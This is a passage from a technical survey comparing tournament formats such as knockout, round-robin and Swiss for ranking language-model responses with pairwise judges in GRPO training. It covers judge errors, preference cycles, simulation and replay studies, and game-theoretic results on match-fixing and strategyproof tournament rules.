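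Repeating matches is another way to protect the best response. Feige and colleagues describe a knockout with one game per pairing in the first round, three in the second, five in the third and so on. The late rounds have few pairings, so repeating their games adds relatively few games to the total. For eight responses and p = 0.8, this takes 15 games instead of 7 and raises the best response's chance of winning from 51% to 68%. With 1,024 competitors, it takes about three times as many games as a plain knockout and raises the chance from 11% to 62%.

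A round-robin protects the best response from judging errors better than a single knockout does, mostly because it uses more comparisons and only slightly because of its format. GRPO encourages any response with an above-average reward, which in a round-robin of eight means at least four wins out of seven. If the best response wins each match with probability 0.8, it falls short 3.3% of the time. In a knockout scored by wins, the average is 7/8 of a win, so the best response is discouraged whenever it loses its first match, which happens 20% of the time. But the round-robin uses 28 comparisons, four times as many as the knockout. If four knockouts with fresh draws are run instead, they also use 28, and the best response ends up below average 4.6% of the time, provided repeated verdicts are independent.

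Compounding is also less serious when several responses are good enough. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses knockouts to choose one of a model's own answers to a question. Suppose half the answers are correct and the judge prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one 80% of the time. Correct answers make up 65% of the survivors after one round and 79% after two, and the winner of a field of eight is correct 89% of the time. A particular correct answer may well lose, but another usually takes its place. This helps someone who wants one good answer, but GRPO still discourages the correct answer that lost.

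Chen and colleagues' guarantee for the knockout requires the judge to do better than chance on every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer. If the judge reliably picks a particular wrong answer over the correct one, repeating the match makes the wrong answer more likely to win. They also analyse a league, where each answer meets several random opponents and the highest average win rate wins. The league can still select a correct answer when the judge is reliably wrong on a few pairs, provided some correct answers have a higher average win rate than every incorrect one.

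Neither condition implies the other. Suppose the only correct response beats each of its seven rivals 60% of the time, while one incorrect response loses to it 60% of the time but always beats the other six. A knockout with enough games per match will nearly always choose the correct response. In a league, the incorrect response averages 6.4 wins and the correct one 4.2, because the incorrect response beats the other six more often.

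Sampling more responses does little to make up for a poor judge. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, study agents that must choose among candidate programs before running them. In an idealised model with normally distributed quality, a judge that picks the better of two programs 61.5% of the time needs 907 candidates to do as well as one that is right 79.4% of the time does with eight.

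### When the judge fails only on close calls

A judge is more likely to confuse two similar responses than an excellent one and a terrible one, so a constant error rate is unrealistic. In *Sorting and Selection with Imprecise Comparisons*, Ajtai, Feldman and colleagues (2015) assume instead that the judge is always right when two items differ in quality by more than δ. When the difference is δ or less, the judge may pick either item, including the one that leads to the worst final result.

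Sorting by wins in a round-robin then never places a response above one that is more than 2δ better. To see why, suppose x is more than 2δ better than y. Anything that y beats can be at most δ better than y, so it is more than δ worse than x, and x beats it too. Since x also beats y, x has more wins. No deterministic method can guarantee an error below 2δ, even if it only has to find the best response.

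In a knockout of eight, the winner can be 3δ worse than the best response. The best can lose its first match to a response δ worse, which loses the semi-final to one a further δ worse, which loses the final to one δ worse again. Below first place there is no such limit. In the knockout example, B finished level with H even though every verdict was correct. Ajtai and colleagues also give a method that matches the round-robin's guarantee with 4n^(3/2) comparisons, but it saves comparisons only when there are more than about 65 competitors, so the full round-robin needs fewer for a group of eight.

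Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, reach a similar conclusion about counting wins without assuming anything about how errors are distributed. They rank items by their true chance of beating a random item and assume that every pair is equally likely to meet. Under these conditions, no method can identify the top k items, or the whole order, from substantially fewer comparisons than counting wins needs. The number required scales with the inverse square of the gap in that chance between neighbouring items, so halving the gap quadruples the number. However, the result holds only up to a large constant factor, and the formal guarantee provides no useful bound for a single round-robin of eight. Knockouts and Swiss tournaments also don't give every pair the same chance of meeting, as the result requires.

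### The expected reward in each format

Let q be the chance that a response beats another random sample from the same policy. If the judge makes no errors and its preferences have no ties or cycles, q is the response's percentile among everything the policy might write for that prompt.

In a round-robin the response wins each match with probability q, so its average win rate is q. In a randomly drawn knockout of eight, it wins its first match with probability q. To win the second as well, it must be better than all three others in its half of the draw, which has probability q³. To win the final it must be better than all seven, with probability q⁷. Its expected number of wins is therefore

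$$q + q^3 + q^7$$

Every tournament of a given format produces the same set of win counts, so the group mean and standard deviation are constant. A response's expected advantage therefore follows directly from its expected number of wins.

| q | Round-robin win rate | Knockout wins | Round-robin advantage | Knockout advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −1.22 | −0.73 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.27 | −0.76 | −0.58 |
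| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.00 | −0.23 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.31 | +0.76 | +0.41 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.11 | +1.22 | +1.17 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.51 | +1.37 | +1.55 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | +1.53 | +2.02 |

Knockout rewards are concentrated on the top responses because q³ and q⁷ are small unless q is close to 1. Moving from the 10th percentile to the 15th adds 0.05 expected wins, while moving from the 90th to the 95th adds 0.40. A response between the 50th and 61st percentiles is better than most of what the policy writes, yet training on knockout rewards discourages it on average. Compared with a round-robin, a knockout gives higher rewards to roughly the top 9% and bottom 35% of responses, and lower rewards to the rest.

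The averages also don't show how much a response's result depends on which other responses the policy samples. Even with a perfect judge, a response at the 75th percentile finishes in the bottom half of a round-robin of eight about 7% of the time. In a knockout, it loses its first match 25% of the time, and training then discourages it.

Some methods estimate q directly. *S-SPPO* (2026) samples five responses per prompt and uses each response's average win rate against the others to estimate its chance of beating the current policy. Its judge returns a probability for every pair, so a narrow preference counts less than a decisive one.

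Like ranks, even an exact q does not reflect margins. Lee and colleagues give an example with programs whose performance is uncertain until they run. One program always scores 0.6. Another scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and otherwise 0. The second wins more often, so a reward based on wins favours it, even though its expected score is about 0.31.

### Why the average win rate never moves

The average win rate in a round-robin is always one half. The same holds for any random matches between a policy's own samples, because each side is equally likely to win. This is why the table of win rates between versions of a policy in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) has 50% all along its diagonal. These results hold even if the judge is inconsistent, as long as the chances of A beating B and B beating A add up to one.

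A policy can learn from a reward whose average cannot rise. Let W(π, μ) be the chance that a response from policy π beats one from policy μ. W(π, π) is always one half, because any improvement makes the policy equally stronger as a competitor and as an opponent. But the update treats the opponents as fixed, moving π in the direction that increases W(π, μ), where μ is a frozen copy of the policy that generated the group. The new policy should beat the old one slightly more than half the time. It then becomes the opponent for the next update, so the comparison starts again from one half.

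Suppose a policy writes only good and bad responses, and a match between two of the same kind counts as half a win. When 10% of its responses are good, a good response has an expected win rate of 0.95 and a bad one 0.45. When 90% are good, these rates fall to 0.55 and 0.05, but the gap between them, which is what training uses, is still 0.5. If the responses are all good or all bad, there is no gap to observe. Similarly, if all eight responses to a prompt contain the same invented statistic, no set of comparisons among them will discourage it.

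### Recovering strengths from an incomplete schedule

Raw win rates are a fair estimate of q if opponents are chosen at random. Otherwise, the distortion that Zhou and colleagues warn of can be large. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. Response A, of strength 0, meets three opponents of strength −1, while response B, of strength 1, meets three of strength 2. A's expected win rate is 73% and B's is 27%, even though B would beat A in 73% of direct matches.

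Fitting strengths corrects for this, provided the schedule links all the responses together, directly or through other responses. If the responses split into two groups with no matches between them, adding the same amount to every strength in one group changes none of the predictions for the matches played, so the data cannot show which group is stronger. A penalty on large strengths still gives each response a definite strength, but it centres each group on zero. Two excellent responses that met only each other would then get the same average strength as two terrible ones that met only each other.

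In the Swiss example, the first round linked the eight responses into four separate pairs, and the second linked them into two separate groups of four. The third round connected all eight. A knockout always connects all its responses by the end, but it uses only seven matches for eight responses, so each link depends on a single verdict and removing any one match would split the responses into two separate groups.

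Whether a schedule is connected depends only on which pairings are played, whereas Ford's condition for finite strengths also depends on who won. For a fixed number of competitors, a connected schedule is enough to recover the true strengths if the number of games in every scheduled pairing grows without limit. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) shows how the shape of the schedule affects accuracy as the number of competitors grows. It treats every comparison as an electrical resistor. The error in the estimated difference between two competitors depends mainly on the resistance between them, with an additional term for how well connected the whole network is. The resistance is lower when many short, separate routes link the two competitors than when one long chain does.

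Applying the resistor calculation to the eight-response examples gives a rough comparison of formats. It assumes that the responses are similar in strength and that errors are independent, and it ignores the dependence of Swiss and knockout pairings on earlier results.

| Schedule | Comparisons | Average resistance between two responses | Typical error, with round-robin = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | 28 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
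| Swiss example | 12 | 0.68 | 1.7 |
| Anchor | 7 | 1.75 | 2.6 |
| Knockout example | 7 | 2.43 | 3.1 |

The Swiss schedule does well for the number of comparisons it uses. The anchor format has a lower error than the knockout with the same number of comparisons, because no two responses are more than two matches apart, while F and G in the knockout are linked only by a chain of five. Comparing new pairs reduces the error more than repeating old comparisons. Repeating every anchor comparison four times would bring the total to 28 and still leave the error about 1.3 times that of a round-robin.

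This advantage of fitted strengths depends on the model being roughly right. Shah and Wainwright found that an algorithm built on Bradley–Terry performed poorly on data that didn't follow the model, while counting wins still performed well. But as Fang and colleagues point out, counting ignores indirect evidence. If A beat B and B beat C, counting doesn't treat that as evidence that A would beat C. A full round-robin leaves little indirect evidence to use, so counting is the safer choice there, but the case for fitting is much stronger when each response faces only three opponents.

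### Choosing the next pair

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a match provides the most information about the difference between two strengths when either side is equally likely to win. A match whose favourite has an 88% chance of winning provides less than half as much information. Swiss pairing follows this principle by matching responses with equal records, but newer methods calculate which pair would be most useful.

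*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) used simulations to test several rules for choosing which pair to compare next, with the marking of school essays in mind. Its model estimates a range of plausible strengths for every item. At low and moderate noise, the best rule was to choose the pair whose result was least predictable. At the highest noise, better rankings came from choosing the comparison expected to spread the estimated strengths furthest apart relative to their remaining uncertainty. A plausible reason is that a result may be unpredictable because the judge cannot tell the two items apart, in which case asking again adds little. At moderate noise, replacing 30% of the verdicts with random ones did little harm to the ranking.

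The comparisons that produce a good ranking may not be the most useful ones for training. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, choose pairs by their effect on the final policy. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs labelled better and worse without computing rewards for a group. Since human labels cost more than extra responses, they generate a large pool of responses and label only selected pairs. A matrix summarises how much the selected pairs reveal about the directions in which the policy could change. They prove upper and lower bounds showing that this matrix governs how far the trained policy falls short of the best possible one. In experiments on film reviews and assistant conversations, their selections needed fewer labels than common rules of thumb.

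Their method chooses all the pairs before anyone labels them, so it adds no waiting. However, it shares its budget across many prompts, whereas a GRPO group needs a reward for each of its eight responses. Eight responses form only 28 pairs, so choosing pairs cleverly also helps much less, and rules that wait for each result before choosing the next pair take longer than a round-robin.

### When preferences form a cycle

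A full set of pairwise winning probabilities for eight responses has 28 independent numbers, as Fang and colleagues' count implies. The Bradley–Terry model has only seven because it places all the responses on a single scale, so it cannot represent a cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. We can work out mathematically how each tournament format handles a cycle, but we have to measure how often language-model judges produce them.

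Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat the other five responses. In a round-robin they have six wins each and share an advantage of +1.12, which seems reasonable because the results give no reason to rank one above another. A knockout produces a single winner. If A meets B in the first round, B is out with an advantage of −0.83, and C later beats A and gets +2.02. With a different draw, A or B would win, so whoever arranges the draw can decide the winner. A three-round Swiss tournament that pairs equal records also leaves one of the three unbeaten every time, and the pairings determine which one.

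Bradley–Terry again gives the three equal strengths, so it predicts even matches although the judge has firm preferences. Elo gives them different ratings because its updates depend on the order of the matches. If the three start at 1000 points with K = 32 and play only each other, with A beating B, then B beating C, then C beating A, they finish on 998.5, 1000.7 and 1000.8. A is last only because its win came first. The differences are tiny, but if the group contained only these three, GRPO would turn them into full-size advantages.

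Cycles also affect training across many groups, because a response's reward then depends on what else the policy tends to write. For example, three styles of answer might beat each other like rock, paper and scissors, with a coin toss deciding matches between equal styles. If the policy writes rock half the time and the others a quarter each, the expected win rates are 0.5 for rock, 0.625 for paper and 0.375 for scissors. A knockout of eight exaggerates the difference: paper averages 1.30 wins, rock 0.80 and scissors 0.60, compared with an overall average of 0.875. Either format makes paper more common, after which scissors begins to do well, so the policy can keep cycling through the styles without getting better at anything.

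Preferences can form a cycle even when the judge is rational. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that cycles commonly arise when the preferences of many users are combined, even if each user cares about only two of the three options. When no single response is best, theorists look for a mixture. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) explains that the minimax winner, also called the von Neumann winner, is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For rock, paper and scissors, it is an equal mix of the three, against which every opponent wins exactly half its matches. If a policy keeps circling during training, its latest version may be far from the minimax winner even when its average over the whole run is close, so *A Minimaximalist Approach* reports that average in its experiments on finding the minimax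 winner.

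## Simulated and replayed tournaments: which format recovers the true order

Mathematical results on ranking are mostly guarantees, and many hold only for very large numbers of competitors. To learn how well a format does on average, researchers simulate it. They assign each competitor a true strength, draw match results at random with probabilities based on those strengths, and compare the final ranking with the true one.

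### Thirty-two players and a million tournaments

*The efficacy of tournament designs* (Sziklai, Biró and Csató, 2022) simulated nine formats with 32 players, running a million tournaments for each of six sets of winning probabilities. In three artificial sets, the better player's chance of winning is 50% plus 1, 5 or 10 percentage points for each place separating the two players in the true ranking. With 1 point per place, the best player beats the worst 81% of the time. With 10 points, a player always beats anyone five or more places below. The other three sets come from the Elo ratings of the entrants in a chess, a football and a tennis competition in 2017.

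Their main measure of accuracy is the number of inversions, meaning pairs of players that the final ranking puts in the wrong order. Thirty-two players form 496 pairs, so a random order has 248 inversions on average. A weighted version counts mistakes near the top more heavily. They also calculate the average true rank of the winner and of the top eight finishers.

Unlike the knockouts used in training, the one in this study has losers play others who lost in the same round, so everyone plays five matches and gets a place from 1 to 32. This takes 80 matches instead of 31.

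| Format for 32 players | Matches | Swiss rounds with as many matches |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout with placement matches | 80 | 5 |
| Eight groups, then knockouts | 112 | 7 |
| Two knockouts with different draws | 160 | 10 |
| Four groups, then knockouts | 176 | 11 |
| Two group stages, then knockouts | 208 | 13 |
| Knockout with three games per pairing | 240 | 15 |
| Round-robin | 496 | 31 |

The round-robin was the most accurate of these, as its cost would suggest. The Swiss system beat all three group formats at equal numbers of matches, whichever probabilities the researchers used. Against the knockout, they also worked out how often a five-round Swiss tournament produced fewer inversions:

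| Winning probabilities | Swiss has fewer inversions |
|---|---|
| 1 point per place | 63.5% |
| 5 points per place | 90.4% |
| 10 points per place | 93.8% |
| Chess ratings | 56.0% |
| Football ratings | 66.8% |
| Tennis ratings | 71.0% |

The Swiss system's advantage over the knockout is large when strengths differ widely and small when the field is even, as in the chess competition. Responses from one policy grow more alike as it improves, so a training group probably looks more like the chess field. The Swiss system would still do better on average, but the knockout would often give the more accurate order in a single group.

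The Swiss system loses most of its advantage when the goal is to pick the winner. With 10 points per place, the knockout roughly matched the Swiss system on the average rank of the winner, extra Swiss rounds did not always help, and the round-robin did surprisingly badly. In that set, the best player is certain to beat nearly everyone, so more matches against close rivals mainly add chances of an unlucky loss.

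All these results assume that a single true order exists and that each match is an independent draw. If A is the favourite against B, and B against C, then A's chance of beating C is at least as high as the favourite's chance in either of those matches. The simulation therefore has no preference cycles, no ties and no bias that affects many matches at once, such as a judge's preference for long responses.

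### Repeated pairings and seeding

Playing each pairing three times in a knockout triples the number of matches but reduces inversions by less than 8%. Two knockouts with different draws give a more accurate ranking than this triple version, with 160 matches instead of 240. Croquet tournaments use this two-draw format, called "draw and process", with the second draw arranged so that players who met early in the first cannot meet early again. Yang and colleagues also repeat the knockout with new draws, but reshuffle them at random.

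Doubling the round-robin helps more, reducing inversions by about 15% with the chess ratings and 40% with 10 points per place, but it requires another 496 matches. Repeating a comparison should help even less with a biased language model, because the simulation treats rematches as independent, while the model may repeat the same error. The exception is repeating the comparison with the pair in the opposite order, which can offset a preference for one position.

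Sziklai and colleagues first seeded players by their true ranking, which improved accuracy by at most about 10%. For a more realistic test, they measured how far players' results differed from what their ratings predicted in 900 performances from six chess tournaments, then varied the simulated strengths by similar amounts. The gain fell to 3% or less, and the Swiss system stayed ahead. Seeding made draw and process less accurate, probably because it interferes with how the second draw separates players.

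This seems to count against the seeded knockout in ArenaRL, though ArenaRL's own comparison ranks the formats differently. A sports organiser has ratings before the tournament starts, whereas ArenaRL uses seven of its 14 comparisons to get a preliminary ranking from the same judge that decides the matches. But a response that loses early in ArenaRL can't recover through placement matches, so good seeding may matter more there than in the simulation.

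### From 32 players to eight

Sziklai and colleagues compare their results with several earlier simulations, some with about as many players as a training group has responses. Appleton (1995) studied eight and 16 players and measured only how often the best player won. The Swiss system did not do well, and draw and process seemed better. Playing three games per knockout pairing also helped the best player considerably with eight players, but modestly with 32. McGarry and Schutz (1997) found that an eight-player knockout ranks the whole field poorly, and that double elimination and, especially, accurate seeding improve the ranking. Scarf and colleagues (2009), using Champions League data, found that formats with group stages keep the final ranking closer to the teams' strengths than knockouts do, but require more matches.

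Results for one field size do not necessarily hold for another. Ryvkin and Ortmann (2008) found that when a few players are exceptionally strong, adding players to a knockout or round-robin can raise the best player's chance of winning at some sizes and lower it at others. The share of comparisons that a Swiss tournament saves also depends on field size. Five rounds among 32 players use 16% of the possible pairings, while three rounds among eight players use 43%.

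With eight responses, a knockout with placement matches and a three-round Swiss tournament are nearly the same. Both take 12 comparisons, and both pair winners with winners and losers with losers in the second round. In the third round, they can differ only in how they pair the four responses with one win and one loss. They differ more in how they rank the responses. A response that loses its first match and wins the next two finishes fifth in the knockout, but it can finish second in the Swiss tournament.

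In the worked example with responses A to H, a knockout with placement matches would produce the order A, C, D, E, B, G, F, H, which has four inversions. The Swiss ranking with Buchholz scores has two and leaves B and E tied. But that draw is a bad one for the knockout, which averages 2.67 inversions over all draws with placement matches and an error-free judge. Swiss win counts always leave two three-way ties, and breaking those at random adds an average of three inversions to any others in the ranking. In a group of eight, the Swiss advantage therefore depends on the tie-break, and a reward based on Swiss wins alone may have no advantage over the knockout.

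More rounds would reduce the ties. Csató and Sziklai simulated Swiss chess team tournaments with 16 and 32 teams, 40,000 times for each setting, and found that accuracy improves with more rounds. For eight responses, each extra round adds four comparisons and another wait for results, and seven rounds make a full round-robin.

They also compared ranking teams by matches won with ranking them by points from the four individual games in each match. Ranking by game points gave the best trade-off between accuracy and keeping the winner in doubt until the last round. Suspense has no value in training, so this result only weakly supports letting a judge report how strongly it prefers one response, as Wu and colleagues do.

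### A simulation of preference data

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos apply these formats to human feedback, but their experiment is also a simulation, with no human raters. They drew true values for 100 items from a normal distribution, made ties more likely between similar items, and measured how closely each method's estimates correlated with the true values.

A full round-robin of 4,950 comparisons reached a correlation of about 0.96. With about 550 comparisons, Swiss pairing did better than Bradley–Terry strengths fitted to random pairs, which did better than win counts or Elo ratings from random pairs. A proposed remedy for clumped scores, starting with random rounds and then switching to Swiss pairing, did worse than using Swiss pairing throughout. Above about 15,000 comparisons, counting wins over repeated round-robins worked best.

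The comparison may be unfair to Bradley–Terry. The published procedure starts with all items at equal strength, takes 20 small steps towards the best fit and stops. With about 11 comparisons per item, the resulting estimates are close to a count of wins minus losses and depend little on who played whom.

The paper's main result, that Swiss InfoGain reportedly beat even the full round-robin, needs more caution. This method pairs items whose result is hardest to predict. The paper gives the number of comparisons it used as around 550 in one place and just under 2,500 in another. The pairing rule as printed also calculates uncertainty from the items' true values, which no real organiser would know. The result for plain Swiss pairing doesn't have this problem.

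### Replaying a real judge's verdicts

A simulated judge makes only the kinds of error programmed into it. In a replay, researchers collect a real judge's verdicts on every pair, then work out what result a tournament would have produced using only some of them. The test therefore includes the real judge's biases and inconsistencies.

*OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) replayed tournaments for ten hard programming problems. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 40 programs for each problem and judged all 780 pairs. The researchers repeatedly drew a subset of the programs and some rounds of random pairs, fitted Bradley–Terry strengths, and checked whether the top-ranked program was correct. They ran 500 trials for each combination of number of programs and number of rounds.

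With 120 model calls for writing and judging, the best split was 20 programs and ten rounds, so each program was compared with about half of the others. Doubling the budget raised the best number of programs by about half and the comparisons per program by a little over a third. In a group of eight, comparing each response with about half of the others would take about 16 comparisons, more than a three-round Swiss tournament but fewer than a round-robin. This is only a rough guide, because success in the replay depended on whether the first choice was correct, not on the rest of the order.

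Zhou, Chai and colleagues also ran their full method on 192 problems. On the 64 hardest, a randomly chosen program was correct 11% of the time. When the judge compared each of a problem's 20 programs with four others, using 40 calls, the top-ranked program was correct 23% of the time, although half of these problems had at least one correct program. Asking the judge 14 times about each program separately whether it was correct did slightly better, at 26%, but took 280 calls.

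The method then rewrites the programs using the judge's criticisms and compares them again. In the last round, it compared each program with ten others instead of four, and the top pick's accuracy rose from 42% to 50%. But the model had also rewritten the programs between the two measurements, so the extra comparisons may not account for the whole gain.

The same procedure could also make results worse. On 82 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, two cycles of judging and rewriting lowered the accuracy of the top pick from 58.5% to 54.3%. Accuracy rose in mathematics, biology and physics but fell from 75% to 50% in humanities and social sciences. The humanities and social sciences figures come from only eight questions, but they fit the explanation that repeated selection helps only where the judge can recognise the better answer.

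### Choosing the best of several answers

The experiment most similar to a training group is by Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*. They sampled eight answers per question and ran a knockout in which five judges voted on each match, each assessing a different aspect such as logic or factual accuracy. They also tried other formats on two chess tasks. In one, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to complete the last move of a game by naming a legal destination square, and the smaller GPT-5-mini judged the answers to 300 such questions.

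| How the answer was chosen | Comparisons | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no selection | 0 | 57.3% |
| Knockout | 7 | 70.0% |
| Three-round Swiss | 12 | 70.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 or 15 | 72.3% |
| Round-robin | 28 | 75.7% |
| Perfect selection | – | 80.0% |

The knockout achieves 56% of the possible improvement and the round-robin achieves 81%. Guan and Du conclude that the knockout captures most of the available signal, which is true, but the round-robin captures considerably more. Results ranged from 68.7% to 71.3% across five random knockout draws, so the small gap between the knockout and the Swiss system could easily be due to chance, while the round-robin's lead looks real.

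In the other task, the models suggested the next move and a chess engine scored the resulting position. This task is closer to open-ended work because quality varies by degree. The knockout did best with GPT-5.2's answers and double elimination did best with Gemini's. The differences between formats were much smaller than the gain from using any of them. The researchers did not report a round-robin for this task.

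The gap between a knockout and a round-robin can be far smaller. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) trains judges to reason before choosing between two answers, and uses them to pick one of eight answers to each mathematics problem. With the larger judge, a knockout picked a correct answer 90.0% of the time, compared with 90.3% for Elo ratings, which the paper bases on a round-robin. Judging each knockout match eight times and taking the majority verdict raised the knockout's result to 90.4%. This beat Elo by 0.1 points but took 56 judge calls, twice as many as judging all 28 pairs once. As in the sports simulation, new pairings were a better use of judge calls than repeated ones.

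In *Joint Consistency*, Yao, Gastpar and colleagues (2026) even found that knockouts outperformed methods that use all the comparisons. They pooled answers from up to 58 models to competition mathematics problems. The knockout chose the correct answer more often than win counts, Elo or Bradley–Terry in all 12 combinations of contest and sample size. In one contest, with half the answers sampled, it scored 94.0%, compared with 68.3% for win counts. This may be partly because the other three methods ranked distinct answers, so an answer given by many models counted no more than an answer given by one.

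When Yao and colleagues used answers only from weaker models, the result reversed. Averaged over six pools of models, the knockout scored 45.8%, counting wins scored 54.0%, and Bradley–Terry scored 55.2%. With the three weakest models, the knockout scored 9.3%, which is worse than the 11.2% from picking an answer at random. Both outcomes are compatible with the theory of Chen, Pan and colleagues, in which a knockout can succeed where averaging over many opponents fails, and vice versa.

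### Finding a winner is an easier task

These selection experiments score only the first choice, so a format can do very well in them and still produce poor training rewards. Suppose four of eight responses are correct, and the judge always prefers a correct response to an incorrect one but chooses at random between two of the same kind. A knockout then selects a correct response every time. But a correct response has a 3/7 chance of meeting another correct one in the first round, and on average it loses half of those matches. About 21% of correct responses therefore lose in the first round and get an advantage of −0.83, the same as most of the incorrect ones. In a round-robin, every correct response beats all four incorrect ones, so it finishes above the average of 3.5 wins.

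*Reward Reasoning Model* uses a knockout to select one answer from 32. For GRPO training, it instead compares each of eight responses with four random opponents and calculates Elo ratings for all eight.

There is much less evidence on how well a format with fewer comparisons orders a whole field when a language model is the judge. In *PSYCHEPASS*, Chen, Wan and colleagues (2026) ranked 12 language models as counsellors with a four-round Swiss tournament, which uses 24 of the 66 possible pairings, and report that the ranking agreed closely with that of a full round-robin. However, each model held long conversations with the same 100 simulated clients, which gives a judge far more evidence than two responses to one prompt. Twelve different models are also likely to vary more in quality than eight samples from one policy.

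## Manipulation: theorems and recorded cases

The simulations and replays assumed that every competitor tries to win and that nobody tampers with the draw. But in sport, a competitor may lose a match on purpose to face easier opponents later. Two competitors may fix their match so that the one with better prospects goes through. An organiser may also choose the draw to help a favourite.

### The limit set by three teams

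Most of the theory assumes only one fairness condition, that a team that wins all its matches must win the tournament. In *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules*, Schneider, Schvartzman and Weinberg (2016) show that every format that meets this condition is still open to match-fixing. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Their chances of winning the tournament add up to 1, so the combined chances of the three pairs average 2/3, and at least one pair has 2/3 or less. If that pair is A and C, C can deliberately lose to A. A has then beaten everyone and must win, which raises the pair's combined chance to 1. The same works for the other two pairs, because the team that lost the pair's own match always beat the third team. Some pair can therefore gain at least 1/3. Adding more teams doesn't prevent this, since A, B and C might all beat every one of them.

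A knockout with a random draw meets this bound exactly. With three teams, one gets a free pass to the final, and in the cycle that team always wins, so each team has a 1/3 chance. For larger fields, Schneider and colleagues match every draw in which a pair could profit with two other draws in which it could not, so the pair profits in at most a third of draws. The bound holds only while the draw is secret. If a pair knows it is in a draw where it could profit, fixing the match can raise its combined chance of winning from 0 to 1, so Schneider and colleagues suggest publishing the draw as late as possible.

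A round-robin that gives the title to the team with the most wins is far more vulnerable to manipulation. Suppose four of eight teams have four wins each, the other four have three, and a random draw breaks ties. If a three-win team that beat one of the leaders had deliberately lost that match, the leader would have five wins and the title. The pair's total chance of winning the title would rise from 1/4 to 1. The possible gain approaches 1 as the number of teams grows.

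These gains assume that the pair knows how every other match will end. Ding and Weinberg (2021), in *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules in the Probabilistic Setting*, assume instead that results are independent and that no team wins any match with probability above 1/2 + ε. The best possible bound then falls from 1/3 to

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{3} + \frac{2\varepsilon^2}{3}$$

The formula can be derived from the three-team cycle. If each favourite wins with probability p = 1/2 + ε and the rule treats the teams alike, A and C together start with a 2/3 chance of winning the tournament. If C throws its match to A, A wins the tournament whenever it also beats B, which has probability p. If B instead beats A and loses to C, which has probability (1 − p)², the three teams form a reversed cycle, and A and C again have a 2/3 chance between them. Their new total is p + ⅔(1 − p)², which exceeds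 2/3 by the amount in the formula. The gain is 0.16 when favourites win 80% of the time and 0.04 when they win 60%. Ding and Weinberg prove that a random knockout still achieves the best possible bound.

Larger coalitions can gain more. Schneider and colleagues showed that some coalition of k teams can always gain at least (k − 1)/(2k − 1), or 2/5 for three teams, and conjectured that some rule limits them to this gain. Schvartzman, Weinberg and colleagues refuted the conjecture in *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* (2019), though their counterexample needs a coalition of 939 teams in a field of 1,878. They also constructed a rule that limits coalitions of any size to a gain of 2/3, but under that rule a single team can sometimes improve its chances by losing.

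In these examples, a pair gains only if the team that loses on purpose cares about its partner's success. In the cycle, C gives up a chance of 1/3 and A gains 2/3, twice as much. Pennock, Schvartzman and Xue (2024), in *Toward Fair and Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Tournaments with Partially Transferable Utilities*, show that no fair rule is safe if a team will throw a match when its partner gains less than double what it loses. At exactly double, they found safe rules by computer for up to six teams, but every earlier rule needed a threshold that grew with the number of teams. Pennock, Schoepflin and Wang (2025), in *Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Teams with a Constant Degree of Selfishness*, found the first rule that works for any number of teams with a fixed threshold, at 12 times the loss. The rule gives credit for the strength of the teams beaten as well as the number of wins.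 The problem disappears if teams care only about themselves, because some fair rules never let a pair improve one member's chances without harming the other's, as Altman and Kleinberg showed in 2010.

### When every place earns a reward

These results all concern a single prize for the winner, whereas GRPO rewards or penalises every place. *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules with Multiple Prizes* (2022) studies prizes for the whole ranking. One case is a prize of (n − i)/(n − 1) for finishing in place i, the formula ArenaRL uses to turn ranks into rewards. For these evenly spaced prizes, Dale, Fielding and colleagues found a ranking rule under which no coalition of any size can gain by fixing its own matches.

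The rule picks a competitor at random, places everyone who beat it above and everyone who lost to it below, and repeats the procedure within each of the two sets, as in the sorting method quicksort. Dale and colleagues prove that a competitor with w wins in the full set of pairwise results has an expected place of n − w, regardless of whom it beat. With evenly spaced prizes, its expected reward is therefore w/(n − 1), which is its round-robin win rate. A coalition of k competitors always gets a total of k(k − 1)/2 wins from its internal matches, so fixing those matches only moves wins between members and leaves the coalition's total expected reward unchanged. If members also throw matches to outsiders, the total falls.

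A developer who already has all 28 results gets the same guarantee by using win rates as rewards, without any random choices. The guarantee fails if the developer first sorts responses by win rate and then assigns evenly spaced rewards, as ArenaRL does with its round-robin. Suppose A beats everyone and the other seven responses have three wins each, with tied responses sharing the average reward for their places. A earns 1 and B earns 3/7. If A loses to B instead, A still finishes first with six wins and earns 1, but B is alone in second place with four wins and earns 6/7. The pair gains 3/7 in total. With win rates as rewards, A would lose 1/7 and B would gain 1/7, so their total would stay the same.

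Quicksort may still be useful because it doesn't need all the results. Sorting eight responses with a consistent judge takes about 17 comparisons on average, and each response's reward, averaged over quicksort's random choices, equals its win rate across all 28 comparisons. Dale and colleagues note that tournaments built on mergesort and bubblesort lack this property. Quicksort's rewards are noisier, though, since one mistaken verdict against an early pivot can move a response many places, and each stage has to wait for the one before it.

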